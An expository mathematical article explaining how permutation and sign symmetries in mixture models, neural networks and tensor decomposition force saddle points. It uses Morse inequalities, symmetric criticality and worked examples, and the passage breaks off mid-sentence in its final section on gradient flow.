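# Why saddle points proliferate in high-dimensional non-convex learning problems with symmetry

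## Critical points, curvature and symmetry: the background

A saddle point of a function is a point where the slope is zero but the function takes both higher and lower values arbitrarily close by. Saddle points matter in machine learning because most training methods work by moving downhill, and near a saddle there is hardly any slope to follow. They are especially common in problems that look for a set of interchangeable parts, such as the clusters in a data set or the neurons in one layer of a network. Reordering the parts changes the list of parameters but not the model, so a solution with ten distinct parts has 10! = 3,628,800 equivalent versions. Ge, Huang and colleagues (2015) observed in *Escaping From Saddle Points* that this kind of symmetry produces exponentially many local minima and saddle points.

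### Slope and curvature

To train a model is to choose its parameters, a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d), so that an objective f(x) becomes small. The objective, or loss, usually measures how badly the model fits the data. The gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of first derivatives and points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step the other way, with some step size α > 0:

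x_new = x − α∇f(x)

The method stands still exactly where the gradient is zero, at what mathematicians call a critical point.

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Every critical point of a convex function, meaning a point where the gradient is zero, is a global minimum. Without convexity, a critical point can be a local minimum (no nearby point is lower), a local maximum or a saddle. Even a local minimum may be spurious, meaning worse than the global minimum.

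Curvature usually settles which of these it is. The Hessian ∇²f is the d × d matrix of second derivatives. It is symmetric, so it has d real eigenvalues with perpendicular eigenvectors, and each eigenvalue is the curvature of f along its eigenvector. Near a critical point x* the gradient term vanishes, which leaves

f(x* + v) ≈ f(x*) + ½ vᵀ∇²f(x*)v

If all eigenvalues of the Hessian at x* are positive, the function curves upward in every direction and x* is a local minimum. If all are negative, x* is a local maximum, and if some are positive and some negative, it is a saddle. *Efficient approaches for escaping higher order saddle points in non-convex optimization* (Anandkumar and Ge, 2016) lists these cases and a fourth, the degenerate case, in which some eigenvalues are zero and the rest have the same sign, so the Hessian alone does not determine the type of critical point.

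The index of a critical point is the number of negative eigenvalues of the Hessian there. The function x² − y² has eigenvalues 2 and −2 at the origin, so its index there is 1. When no eigenvalue is zero, a critical point in d dimensions is a minimum if its index is 0, a maximum if its index is d, and a saddle otherwise. In two dimensions, every such saddle has index 1. In a thousand dimensions, the index can be anything from 1 to 999, so the function may curve downward along only one eigenvector or along all but one.

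A saddle is strict if its Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue, in which case second derivatives are enough to find a way down. The simplest non-strict saddle is the origin of f(x) = x³. The function falls to the left and rises to the right, so the origin is neither a minimum nor a maximum, yet the first and second derivatives are both zero there. They are also zero at the origin of x⁴, which is a minimum, so no method that uses only the slope and curvature at that point can tell the two functions apart. Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg (2025), in *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up*, note that a non-strict saddle is always degenerate. If it had no zero eigenvalue, all its eigenvalues would be positive and it would be a minimum.

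Some flat saddles are harder to detect than the one in x³. Anandkumar and Ge give the example x²y + y². Along every straight line through the origin, this function either has a local minimum at the origin or is constant. Along the parabola y = −x²/2, however, it equals −x⁴/4, which decreases away from the origin. Anandkumar and Ge proved that finding a point that passes even the fourth-order version of the minimum test is NP-hard, so nobody expects an efficient general method.

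Flat saddles also occur outside contrived examples. Achour and colleagues mention ½(xyz − 1)², which amounts to fitting the number 1 with a three-layer linear network that has one weight per layer. Near the origin this is ½ − xyz plus much smaller terms, so the Hessian is zero at the origin. With two layers, the function becomes ½(xy − 1)², and the saddle at the origin is strict because the Hessian there has eigenvalues 1 and −1. The difference matters in practice because gradient descent from a random start almost never converges to a strict saddle, as Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues proved in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016).

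Definitions of a strict saddle vary a little. Lee and colleagues include local maxima with negative curvature, while Anandkumar and Ge also require a positive eigenvalue. The difference matters only when comparing saddle counts from papers that use different definitions.

### Symmetry groups, orbits and fixed subspaces

A symmetry of an objective f is an invertible transformation g of the parameters that leaves its value unchanged: f(g·x) = f(x) for every x. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) point out in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* that these transformations form a group, since combining two symmetries or inverting one gives another symmetry. The full group is often hard to describe, so researchers work with a subgroup they understand, such as all reorderings of the model's parts.

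The orbit of a point is the set of points the group can map it to. For k distinct parts, reordering gives an orbit of k! points. If each part may also change sign, the orbit has 2ᵏ·k! points, which is about 3.7 billion for ten parts. The objective has the same value at all of them. Because reorderings and sign flips only permute or reflect the coordinate axes, the gradients and Hessians at any two points of an orbit are also the same up to the order and signs of their entries. So if one point in an orbit is critical, they all are, with the same index, and this applies to saddles as well as solutions.

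Some points have smaller orbits because part of the group leaves them unchanged. For example, swapping the first two parts does nothing if they are equal. If exactly two of ten parts are equal, the orbit still has 10!/2 = 1,814,400 points. A critical point with two or more equal parts is called a merged point. The points that a subgroup leaves unchanged form its fixed subspace, which for this swap contains every arrangement whose first two parts are equal. A direction that leaves this subspace by making the two parts unequal is called a symmetry-breaking direction.

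*Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) studies "permutation points", where two neurons in the same layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights, and shows that these points lie on smooth paths between equivalent global minima.

### Where the symmetries come from

Mixture models are the simplest example. A Gaussian mixture treats each data point as a draw from one of k bell-shaped clusters, each with its own weight, centre and spread. The density is a sum over clusters, so reordering the clusters does not change it. If the best fit to some height data has centres at 160 and 175 centimetres, either cluster can be called cluster 1. Jain and Kar (2017), in *Non-convex Optimization for Machine Learning*, trace the saddles in such problems to this freedom, because two orderings of the best answer are both optimal but a blend of them generally is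 not.

Tensor problems add signs. A fourth-order tensor is a four-dimensional array of numbers, with entries T_ijkl, just as a matrix is a two-dimensional one. The simplest kind is a rank-one component, built from a single vector u by multiplying its coordinates:

(u⊗u⊗u⊗u)_ijkl = u_i u_j u_k u_l

Replacing u with −u does not change the tensor u⊗u⊗u⊗u, because the four minus signs cancel. With three factors, the tensor would change sign. The decomposition problem is to recover perpendicular unit vectors from a sum of fourth-order tensors of this form, one for each vector. The vectors are unique up to order and sign.

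That uniqueness is special to higher orders and fails for matrices. In the plane, let e₁ and e₂ be perpendicular unit vectors. The sum e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ is the identity matrix, and any other perpendicular pair of unit vectors gives the same sum, so the matrix does not determine the pair. The corresponding fourth-order tensor does determine it, up to reordering and sign flips. Feeding a vector v into all four slots of the tensor built from e₁ and e₂ gives v₁⁴ + v₂⁴, which is 1 at v = e₁. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees changes the value at the same v to ½.

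In a neural network the interchangeable parts are the hidden neurons. A network with one hidden layer computes

Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

where neuron j has incoming weights wⱼ, a bias bⱼ and an outgoing weight aⱼ, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function, the activation. Reordering the triples (wⱼ, bⱼ, aⱼ) reorders the sum and changes nothing, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) spells out. Deeper networks have this freedom separately in every hidden layer. *Flat oceans* (2026) writes it as a permutation matrix applied to one layer's weights and its inverse applied to the next, so that the two cancel.

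The activation function can create further symmetries. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of a tanh neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the function the network computes. Zhao and colleagues report that, under known conditions, two sets of parameters for a tanh network compute the same function only if they differ by neuron reorderings or sign flips. In transformers, the networks behind current language models, whole attention heads can also be swapped without changing the output.

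### Separate copies and connected families

Reorderings and sign flips are discrete symmetries, meaning they can't be applied partially. A discrete symmetry by itself turns one solution into separate copies. If the original is isolated, meaning that no other minimum lies arbitrarily close to it, each copy is isolated too.

A continuous symmetry can move one solution gradually into another while keeping the objective at its minimum. *From Symmetry to Geometry* (Zhang, Qu and Wright, 2020) illustrates this with phase retrieval, the problem of recovering a signal from magnitudes alone. In its simplest example, the unknown is a single complex number x₀, and the objective is a multiple of (|x|² − |x₀|²)². Every x with the same magnitude as x₀ is a solution, so the minima form a circle around a local maximum at zero. At each minimum, the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue along the circle and a positive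 one across it. If x and x₀ are restricted to real numbers, the only minima are two isolated points, x₀ and −x₀, with the local maximum between them.

Matrix factorisation is a more common example. If Y = AX, then Y = (AR)(R⁻¹X) for any invertible matrix R. Ge and colleagues contrast this with tensor decomposition, because the equivalent solutions in matrix factorisation form continuous families and need not have saddles between them. Matrix factorisation does have saddles, but for other reasons. Ge and colleagues call a function "strict saddle" only if every local minimum has strictly positive curvature in all directions, which excludes any function with a circle of minima.

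Many networks have both kinds of symmetry. With the ReLU activation, which outputs max(0, z), multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the network's output unchanged. A layer of h ReLU neurons therefore has h! orderings, each with h continuous scaling factors. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that activations such as tanh lack this scaling symmetry, but that neurons can be reordered with any activation.

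### A worked example: two numbers

The smallest useful example has two parameters. Find two numbers whose sum is 0 and whose product is −1, by minimising

L(a, b) = (a + b)² + (ab + 1)²

The numbers are the roots of x² − 1, and their order doesn't matter, so L(a, b) = L(b, a). The symmetry group contains the identity and the swap of a and b. The fixed subspace of the swap is the line a = b.

At a critical point both partial derivatives vanish:

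2(a + b) + 2b(ab + 1) = 0

2(a + b) + 2a(ab + 1) = 0

Subtracting one equation from the other gives (b − a)(ab + 1) = 0, so either ab = −1 or a = b. If ab = −1, the equations reduce to a + b = 0, which leaves (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If a = b, they reduce to 2a(a² + 3) = 0, whose only real solution is a = 0, so the third and last critical point is (0, 0).

The Hessian has diagonal entries 2 + 2b² and 2 + 2a², and both off-diagonal entries are 4 + 4ab. At (1, −1) and at (−1, 1) it is four times the identity matrix, so both points are minima, and L = 0 at each. They are isolated, and the swap exchanges them. At the origin L = 1 and the Hessian is

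[ 2  4 ]
[ 4  2 ]

with eigenvalue 6 along (1, 1) and −2 along (1, −1). The origin is a strict saddle of index one. It is also a merged point, since the two numbers coincide there, and it lies exactly halfway between the two solutions.

The eigenvalues describe how L curves at the origin along each eigenvector. If both numbers equal t, then L = t⁴ + 6t² + 1, which is smallest at t = 0, so the origin is the best solution that keeps the numbers equal. If the numbers are allowed to differ and are set to t and −t, then L = (1 − t²)², which drops from 1 at the origin to 0 at either solution.

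Each step of gradient descent with step size α multiplies the difference a − b by 1 + 2α(ab + 1). A run that starts with a = b therefore keeps them equal and, if α is small, converges to the saddle at the origin. Any initial difference grows once the run is near the origin.

Zhang and colleagues found this layout in a range of larger problems: minima at the symmetric copies of the true solution, other critical points at balanced combinations of those copies, and negative curvature in the directions that break the symmetry. They call these patterns slogans rather than theorems because the proofs cover specific problems under restrictive conditions and counterexamples are easy to build.

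The swap symmetry alone is not enough to produce a saddle. Suppose we instead look for two numbers with sum 2 and product 1 by minimising (a + b − 2)² + (ab − 1)². This objective is just as symmetric, but its solution is (1, 1), which the swap leaves unchanged, so swapping gives no second solution. The same algebra as before shows that (1, 1) is the only critical point. Moving from it to (1 + t, 1 − t) now raises the objective, though only by t⁴.

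## Why isolated optima related by symmetry force saddles to exist

The solutions that give rise to saddles are ones that the symmetry moves, unlike (1, 1) in the last example, which it leaves fixed. The usual justification for this takes a sentence or two, but a full proof is longer and needs conditions that some learning problems don't meet.

### Averaging two solutions

Jain and Kar give the usual justification, which is that a blend of two orderings is generally worse than either. In the height example, averaging the two orderings puts both clusters at 167.5 centimetres.

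If two points both minimise a convex function, so does every point on the segment between them. An average of two solutions that isn't itself a solution therefore proves that the objective is not convex. Averaging a solution over all k! orderings of its parts sets every part equal to their mean, and if the objective were convex, this average would be a solution too. So if a problem has solutions but none with all parts equal, its objective can't be convex in these parameters. Ge and colleagues point out that the standard relaxations of convexity, such as quasi-convexity, don't cover such problems either, because the functions studied there still have only one critical point.

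A poor average of the optima doesn't by itself prove that saddles lie between them, although Jain and Kar draw that conclusion from it. The objective has a highest point somewhere on the segment between two optima, and its slope along the segment is zero there, but its slope perpendicular to the segment need not be zero.

### Looking for a pass between two minima

Proving that a critical point exists takes a mountain-pass argument. Let A and B be two strict minima of f, which are points where f is lower than at every other point nearby. Any path from A to B has to climb. Let c be the greatest lower bound of the highest values that f reaches on these paths. The claim is that f has a critical point at height c.

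Suppose instead that near height c the size of the gradient stays above some fixed positive amount. Take a path whose highest point is barely above c, and slide all its points a short way downhill. The ends stay where they are, because the gradient is zero at A and B. Every point near height c drops by at least a fixed amount, so the whole path now lies below c, which contradicts the definition of c. The gradient must therefore get arbitrarily small at heights close to c. If this happens within a bounded region, some point in the region has height c and zero gradient. If the critical points are also isolated and the space has at least two dimensions, at least one critical point at height c is a saddle.

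The weak spot is the bounded region. A function that grows without limit in every direction, which mathematicians call coercive, always provides one. Without coercivity the conclusion can fail, as it does for

f(x, y) = (x²y − x − 1)² + (x² − 1)²

This function is never negative and equals zero only at (1, 2) and (−1, 0). Its derivative in y is 2x²(x²y − x − 1), which vanishes only if x = 0 or x²y = x + 1. If x = 0, the derivative in x is 2, so that line contains no critical point. If x²y = x + 1, then x can't be zero, and the derivative in x reduces to 4x(x² − 1), which then vanishes only at x = 1 and x = −1, so the two minima are the only critical points.

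Any path between the two minima still has to climb, since it must cross the line x = 0, where f equals 2 everywhere. Crossing at a constant y = 10 means climbing to about 2.05, and crossing at y = 100 means climbing to about 2.005. This height approaches 2 as y grows but never reaches it, so no crossing is the lowest. *no critical point between two peaks* (2017), a post on John D. Cook's blog, presents the same surface upside down.

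That function has no symmetry linking its minima, so one might hope that symmetry would rescue the argument. It doesn't. Let x be half the difference between two interchangeable numbers, let y be some third parameter, and minimise

(x² − 1)² + (eʸ − x²)²

Swapping the two numbers changes the sign of x and leaves the objective unchanged. The minima are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the same kind of calculation shows that there are no other critical points. On the line x = 0, where the two numbers are equal, the objective is 1 + e²ʸ, which falls towards 1 without reaching it as y decreases. Adding a small penalty such as 0.01(x² + y²) makes the objective coercive and creates a saddle near (0, −2). Weight decay, a common penalty on the squared size of a network's parameters, has this effect. Without a penalty, network losses can also keep falling as the parameters go to infinity, as a later section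 describes.

### Counting the passes

One more condition turns existence into a count. Suppose that f is coercive and that no critical point has a zero Hessian eigenvalue. Now imagine water rising through the landscape. A new pool forms each time the water reaches a minimum. Two pools can join only at a critical point of index one, because there the ground just below the water level consists of two separate pieces, one on each side of the pass. At a critical point of index two or more, the lower ground nearby is already connected, so reaching it joins nothing new. Each index-one point can join at most two pools, and eventually all the water is one body. This gives one of the Morse inequalities, named after the mathematician Marston Morse:

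number of index-one critical points ≥ number of minima − 1

The inequality also holds on a compact connected space such as a sphere, which matters for tensor problems that look for a unit vector.

A solution with k distinct parts has k! copies, or 2ᵏ·k! with free signs. There must be at least one fewer index-one saddles than copies, which for ten parts means at least 3,628,799 saddles, or 3,715,891,199 with free signs.

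The true number can be much larger. Jain and Kar take x⁴ − 4x² + 4, which has minima at ±√2 and a maximum at 0, and add up one copy per coordinate. At a critical point of the sum, each coordinate can independently be any of those three values, so d coordinates give 3ᵈ critical points. Of these, 2ᵈ are minima, one is a maximum and the rest are saddles. Ten coordinates give 1,024 minima and 58,024 saddles. The inequality requires only 1,023 index-one saddles, but this function has 5,120.

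A version of the two-number problem with three numbers shows how the pieces fit together. Look for three numbers that are the roots of x³ − x, namely −1, 0 and 1, by minimising

(a + b + c)² + (ab + bc + ca + 1)² + (abc)²

This function is coercive, and solving for its critical points gives exactly 13:

| Critical points | How many | Index | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orderings of (−1, 0, 1) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
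| Orderings of (−0.51, −0.51, 1.09) | 3 | 1 | 0.107 |
| Orderings of (0.51, 0.51, −1.09) | 3 | 1 | 0.107 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With six minima, there must be at least five index-one saddles. An orbit of points with two equal numbers has only three members, so one orbit is not enough, and here a second orbit supplies the rest. The repeated number is ±√(∛2 − 1). The minima and saddles alternate around a ring centred on the origin. Neighbouring minima differ by a swap of the two lowest or the two highest numbers, so a path that completely reverses the order must cross three saddles or climb over the origin.

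In this example, averaging (−1, 0, 1) and (0, −1, 1) gives a point close to the saddle, but not the saddle itself. At the midpoint, (−0.5, −0.5, 1), the gradient is nonzero and the objective is 0.125, slightly higher than at the saddle.

If a coercive function has finitely many critical points, and its Hessian has no zero eigenvalues at any of them, then the number of minima, minus the number of index-one points, plus the number of index-two points, and so on, equals 1. Here there are six minima, six index-one points and one index-two point, and 6 − 6 + 1 = 1.

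Neural networks often don't meet the conditions for this count. In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) consider a network with the smallest layer widths that allow zero loss, and assume that its zero-loss points are isolated and differ only in the order of their neurons. With two hidden layers of ten neurons, that makes (10!)², or about 13 trillion minima. They prove that one extra neuron per layer is enough to connect all of these minima into a single set, so the loss doesn't have to rise on the way from one ordering to another.

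Even when the minima are isolated, the Hessian can have zero eigenvalues elsewhere. An example is the permutation points in *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles*, where two neurons coincide. Because the two neurons have the same incoming weights, shifting outgoing weight from one to the other doesn't change the network's output, so the loss is flat in that direction. The mountain-pass argument still works for a coercive loss with such points, but the Morse count no longer follows.

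### Critical points inside fixed subspaces

The arguments so far show that saddles exist but not where they are. Symmetry also gives a direct way to find critical points through the principle of symmetric criticality, which Richard Palais set out in 1979.

The proof is short for reorderings and sign flips. These symmetries preserve distances, so applying one of them to a point applies it to the gradient as well: ∇f(g·x) = g·∇f(x). If g leaves x unchanged, then ∇f(x) = g·∇f(x), so g leaves the gradient unchanged too. The gradient at a point of a fixed subspace therefore lies in that subspace. At a minimum of f over the subspace, the gradient also has no component along the subspace, so it is zero. The constrained minimum is therefore a critical point of the whole objective.

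Xie and Smidt (2025), in *A Tale of Two Symmetries*, describe this for a network in which two neurons in a layer have the same incoming and outgoing weights. The layer behaves as if it had one fewer neuron, so a minimum of the loss for the smaller network gives a critical point for the larger one. The two neurons also receive identical gradient updates, so gradient descent never separates them.

Each way of grouping the k parts into blocks of equal parts has a fixed subspace. Three parts can be grouped in five ways: all different, all equal, or any one of the three pairs equal. The number of ways to group k parts is the kth Bell number.

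| Parts k | Orderings k! | Orderings with signs 2ᵏ·k! | Groupings (Bell number) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 48 | 5 |
| 4 | 24 | 384 | 15 |
| 5 | 120 | 3,840 | 52 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 3,715,891,200 | 115,975 |

Many groupings differ only in which parts they put together, so the 115,975 groupings of ten parts have only 42 patterns of block sizes. Sign flips create more fixed subspaces, such as those where a part is zero or one part is the negative of another.

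If f is coercive, it has a minimum on each of these subspaces, and every such minimum is a critical point. These need not be 115,975 different saddles, because minima from different subspaces may coincide. For example, the best fit with the first two parts equal may also have the third part equal. If f isn't coercive, a subspace may contain no critical point at all, as in the exponential example above. Even when a critical point exists, it may be a minimum of the whole objective.

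### Curvature in the symmetry-breaking directions

Whether a merged point is a saddle depends on its Hessian. At a point that g leaves unchanged, the Hessian commutes with g, so it maps the fixed subspace to itself and the perpendicular, symmetry-breaking directions to themselves. The Hessian therefore splits into two blocks. If the point is a minimum within the fixed subspace, the block for that subspace has no negative eigenvalues, so any negative eigenvalue must come from the symmetry-breaking block.

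Suppose m parts coincide and each is a vector of p numbers. Let A be the p × p block of second derivatives for one part and B the block that couples two of them. The curvature is A + (m − 1)B when all m parts move together and A − B when they move relative to each other with their mean fixed. Each eigenvalue of A − B appears m − 1 times in the full Hessian. In the two-number problem from the first section, A = 2 and B = 4 at the origin, which gives the eigenvalues 6 and −2 found there.

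For a squared-error loss, A − B determines the curvature when one of two identical neurons shifts by v and the other by −v. To first order their changes cancel, so the output changes only at second order. The loss then changes by the average of the residual (the model's output minus the target) times that second-order change, so splitting the neurons helps only if it pushes the output towards the target. If the fit is already perfect, the residual is zero and so is the curvature. The same cancellation is why moving the two coordinates apart, starting from (1, 1), raised the objective by only t⁴ in the earlier example.

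A one-parameter family shows that symmetry doesn't fix the sign. Let s be the sum of two numbers and x half their difference, and minimise

s² + (x² − 1)²(x² + q), with q > 0

For every q, this objective is coercive and symmetric under swapping, and its global minima are at s = 0, x = ±1. The merged point s = x = 0 is always critical. Its curvature in the x direction is 2(1 − 2q), so it is a saddle when q is above ½ and a spurious minimum when q is below ½. At q = 0.2, the objective's value there is 0.2, and the merged point is separated from the solutions by two saddles at x = ±0.45, where the two numbers are unequal. The mountain-pass argument holds for every q, but it doesn't imply that the pass is a merged point.

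Xie and Smidt found a less artificial case in equivariant networks, whose weights satisfy constraints that build a known symmetry of the data into the model. Reordering the neurons can break those constraints, so the constrained network may lose a symmetry that the unconstrained one has. If the old fixed subspace has exactly one dimension less than the constrained parameter space, it still cuts that space in two, and the path of steepest descent can't cross it. Xie and Smidt prove that, if the loss rises far from the origin and no critical point is degenerate, a minimum off the subspace implies another minimum. The second minimum could be a reordered copy of the first in an unconstrained network, but the two sides needn't be equivalent once the weights are constrained. Xie and Smidt's experiments with small ReLU networks show that the second minimum can then be spurious.

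### More parts or larger parts

A model with k parts of p numbers each has kp parameters, but the counts k!, 2ᵏ·k! and the Bell numbers depend only on k, so high dimension by itself doesn't produce saddles of this kind. Two parts with a million numbers each have only two orderings, and the Morse inequality then guarantees only one saddle. With ten parts of one number each, it guarantees more than three million.

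Larger parts do change the index of the merged points. If all ten parts coincide and each has a thousand numbers, every negative eigenvalue of A − B counts nine times, so the symmetry-breaking directions alone can contribute up to 9,000 to the index.

Parts that are vectors can also swap places without meeting. Two numbers on a line can't swap unless they are equal at some moment, but two points in a plane can go around each other. Let x = (x₁, x₂) be half the difference between two such points, hold their mean at zero, and minimise (|x|² − 1)² + x₂². The solutions are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The merged point x = 0 has value 1 and negative curvature in both directions, so its index is two. The index-one saddles are at (0, ±0.71), with value 0.75, where the two points are well apart. The swap with the lowest barrier rotates the points past each other. With vector-valued parts, the saddles in the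 Morse count can therefore be entirely separate from the merged points.

### Certifying critical points without finding them

Working through fixed subspaces one at a time is slow. Liu (2026), in *A General Topological Symmetry Index for Critical Orbits*, gives a method for proving that critical points with a particular symmetry exist without solving for them. The method extends the alternating sum from the Morse argument, which, for a bounded region, depends only on the gradient along the region's boundary. Liu's index assigns an integer to each type of symmetry, and if that integer is non-zero, the region contains a critical point with at least that much symmetry.

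The main example is a student network with four neurons and four inputs, trained to reproduce a teacher network whose four neurons each take one input. The activation is softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), a smooth approximation of ReLU. All outgoing weights are fixed at 1, and the loss includes a small penalty on the fourth power of the weights' overall size. The symmetry group reorders the neurons and the inputs separately. Liu shows that every critical point lies within distance 10 of the origin, then numerically computes one where all 16 weights equal 0.26352.

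At that point all four neurons coincide, and the Hessian splits as described above:

| Direction | Eigenvalue | Multiplicity |
|---|---|---|
| All weights change equally | 1.1472 | 1 |
| Neurons stay equal, weights within each neuron become unequal | 0.9486 | 3 |
| Neurons separate, weights within each neuron stay equal | −0.0452 | 3 |
| Neurons separate, weights within each neuron become unequal | −0.1128 | 9 |

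The directions of negative curvature are exactly those that pull the neurons apart. Here A − B has four negative eigenvalues, each appearing three times, so the index is 12.

Liu then subtracts this point's contribution from the total for the whole ball. The remainder is non-zero, so the ball must contain other critical points, and Liu uses the index to identify six symmetry types for them. One type has three identical neurons, another has two pairs of identical neurons, and a third has one value on the diagonal of the weight matrix and another everywhere else, like the teacher.

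The method requires a twice-differentiable loss and a region with no critical points on its boundary. It doesn't apply to the scaling symmetry of ReLU networks, because that group is not compact. An entry of zero is inconclusive because the contributions of several critical points can cancel, and a non-zero entry isn't enough to distinguish a saddle from a minimum. But the method can handle degenerate critical points, which the Morse count can't. Liu demonstrates this on a toy transformer where every critical point in the chosen region has four zero eigenvalues. This is weaker evidence about real transformers, because Liu designed a penalty term to create those critical points.

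### How much symmetry searches find

None of these results implies that all critical points are symmetric. In *Ubiquitous Symmetry at Critical Points Across Diverse Optimization Landscapes*, Schneider (2025) looked for asymmetric ones in several new problems, including functions on finite projective spaces, values on the vertices of an octahedron or of a graph made of separate pairs, and particles in a plane. Schneider used gradient descent, which tends to find minima, and Newton's method, which can also converge to saddles, then checked which of the problem's symmetries left each critical point unchanged.

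In the projective, octahedral and paired problems, every critical point had some symmetry, though sometimes only a single swap. The particle results were more mixed. With seven particles that could merge, all 30 critical points had at least two particles in the same place. With four particles, two of the eight critical points had no particles in the same place, so no reordering left them unchanged. When Schneider added a repulsion that prevented merging, no reordering left any critical point unchanged.

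Schneider then used a looser measure, which counts the reorderings that preserve the interactions between particles even if they move the particles themselves. By that measure, all these points had some symmetry. For example, the best arrangement of four repelling particles has eight such reorderings, the same as the number of symmetries of a square.

Schneider also ran one problem about 30 million times from different starting points. Every run ended at one of four symmetric minima that earlier runs had already found. This is good evidence that asymmetric minima in that problem are absent or very hard to reach, but it is weaker evidence about asymmetric saddles, which gradient descent rarely finds.

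The pattern can't hold for every symmetric objective. If the targets in the three-number problem are changed so that the solution is 0, 1 and 3, the objective is still symmetric under reordering. But the three numbers are all different, so every reordering changes each of the six global minima.

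## Finding one component of an orthogonal tensor

The search for one component of an orthogonal fourth-order tensor is a rare learning problem in which every critical point has an exact formula. Let a₁, …, a_d be perpendicular unit vectors in d dimensions, and let

T = Σᵢ aᵢ⊗aᵢ⊗aᵢ⊗aᵢ

For a unit vector u, T(u,u,u,u) = Σᵢ (aᵢ·u)⁴. This sum reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when u = ±aᵢ for some i, so maximising it over the unit sphere finds a component up to sign.

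Tensors like this arise in independent component analysis, which separates independent sources, such as several voices, from sensor recordings that mix them. In a simple version that Ge and colleagues use, each source sᵢ is +1 or −1 at random and a data point is y = Σᵢ sᵢaᵢ. The average of (u·y)⁴ is then 3 − 2T(u,u,u,u), so the directions that minimize this average are the components.

### Every critical point

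Let xᵢ = aᵢ·u be the coordinates of u along the components. The problem is then to minimise

f(x) = −Σᵢ xᵢ⁴, subject to Σᵢ xᵢ² = 1

Reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs leaves the objective unchanged, so the symmetry group has 2ᵈ·d! elements. A solution has only 2d copies, counting itself, because many of these symmetries leave it where it is. For example, swapping two of the zeros in (1, 0, …, 0) has no effect.

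A point x on the sphere is critical if the gradient has no component along the surface, which means the gradient is a multiple of x. So some number c satisfies −4xᵢ³ = c·xᵢ for every i, and each coordinate is either zero or has xᵢ² = −c/4. If p coordinates are nonzero, their squares are equal and sum to 1, so each of these coordinates is ±1/√p, and f = −1/p.

Symmetric criticality gives the same points without calculus. Let x be a point with p coordinates equal to 1/√p and the rest zero. Reordering the p equal coordinates or flipping the sign of any zero leaves x unchanged. The only points that all these symmetries leave unchanged are those on the line through x and the origin. The gradient along the sphere at x must lie on that line and also be perpendicular to it, so it is zero. The calculation with c also shows that there are no other critical points.

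To find the curvature, move away from x along a great circle in a unit direction v perpendicular to x. The second derivative of f is

−12 Σᵢ xᵢ²vᵢ² + 4 Σᵢ xᵢ⁴

where the second term comes from the curvature of the sphere itself. If v involves only the p nonzero coordinates, this equals −12/p + 4/p = −8/p. There are p − 1 independent directions of this kind, because v must be perpendicular to x. If v involves only the zero coordinates, the curvature is 4/p, and there are d − p such directions.

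The index is therefore p − 1. Points with p = 1 are the solutions, points with p = d are maxima of f, and those with 1 < p < d are strict saddles. The directions of negative curvature break the symmetry by making the equal coordinates unequal. Mixing in a component that is absent from x raises f.

### Counting the saddles

There are C(d,p) ways to choose the p nonzero coordinates and 2ᵖ ways to choose their signs. Adding up C(d,p)·2ᵖ for p from 1 to d gives 3ᵈ − 1, because each coordinate is positive, negative or zero, and they can't all be zero.

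| Nonzero coordinates p | Index | Value of f | Number for d = 3 | Number for d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 6 | 20 |
| 2 | 1 | −1/2 | 12 | 180 |
| 3 | 2 | −1/3 | 8 | 960 |
| 4 | 3 | −1/4 | | 3,360 |
| 5 | 4 | −1/5 | | 8,064 |
| 6 | 5 | −1/6 | | 13,440 |
| 7 | 6 | −1/7 | | 15,360 |
| 8 | 7 | −1/8 | | 11,520 |
| 9 | 8 | −1/9 | | 5,120 |
| 10 | 9 | −1/10 | | 1,024 |

For d = 3, the critical points line up with a cube centred on the sphere, with its faces perpendicular to the axes. The 6 minima lie in the directions of the face centres, the 12 saddles in the directions of the edge midpoints and the 8 maxima in the directions of the corners. The alternating sum from the Morse argument is 6 − 12 + 8 = 2, the Euler characteristic of an ordinary sphere.

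For d = 10 there are 20 minima, 1,024 maxima and 58,004 saddles. The Morse inequality guarantees only 19 index-one saddles, but there are 180, one midway between each pair of solutions except opposites such as a₁ and −a₁. Nineteen well-chosen saddles are enough to link all 20 solutions, and the other 161 provide alternative routes.

Siu (2026), in *The Global Topology of Orthogonally Decomposable Tensor Landscapes*, argues that such landscapes are simpler than their number of critical points suggests. Siu pairs each critical point that creates a topological feature, such as a separate region or a loop, with the one that removes it, and finds that the two usually have similar values. With equal weights, as here, going from p = 7 to p = 8, for example, changes f by only 1/56. The solutions are an exception, because getting from one to another means climbing from −1 to −½, more than half of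 the function's range.

### Why descent finds a component

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. On the sphere it obeys

dxᵢ/dt = 4xᵢ(xᵢ² − s), where s = Σⱼ xⱼ⁴

Here s is an average of the squared coordinates, weighted by the squares themselves. Coordinates whose squares exceed this average grow in size, and the others shrink. For any two nonzero coordinates the average cancels out:

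d/dt ln|xᵢ/xⱼ| = 4(xᵢ² − xⱼ²)

So the larger of two coordinates keeps growing relative to the smaller one. No coordinate changes sign or overtakes another in size. If one coordinate is the largest at the start, all the others shrink to zero and the flow converges to that component, with its original sign. If exactly p coordinates tie for the largest, they stay tied, and the flow converges to the critical point where those p are equal in size. Exact ties have probability zero under a random start, so almost no runs converge to any of the 58,004 saddles.

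A near tie delays the run. Close to a critical point with p equal coordinates, small differences between them grow like e^(8t/p), so escaping takes a time of about

(p/8)·ln(1/gap)

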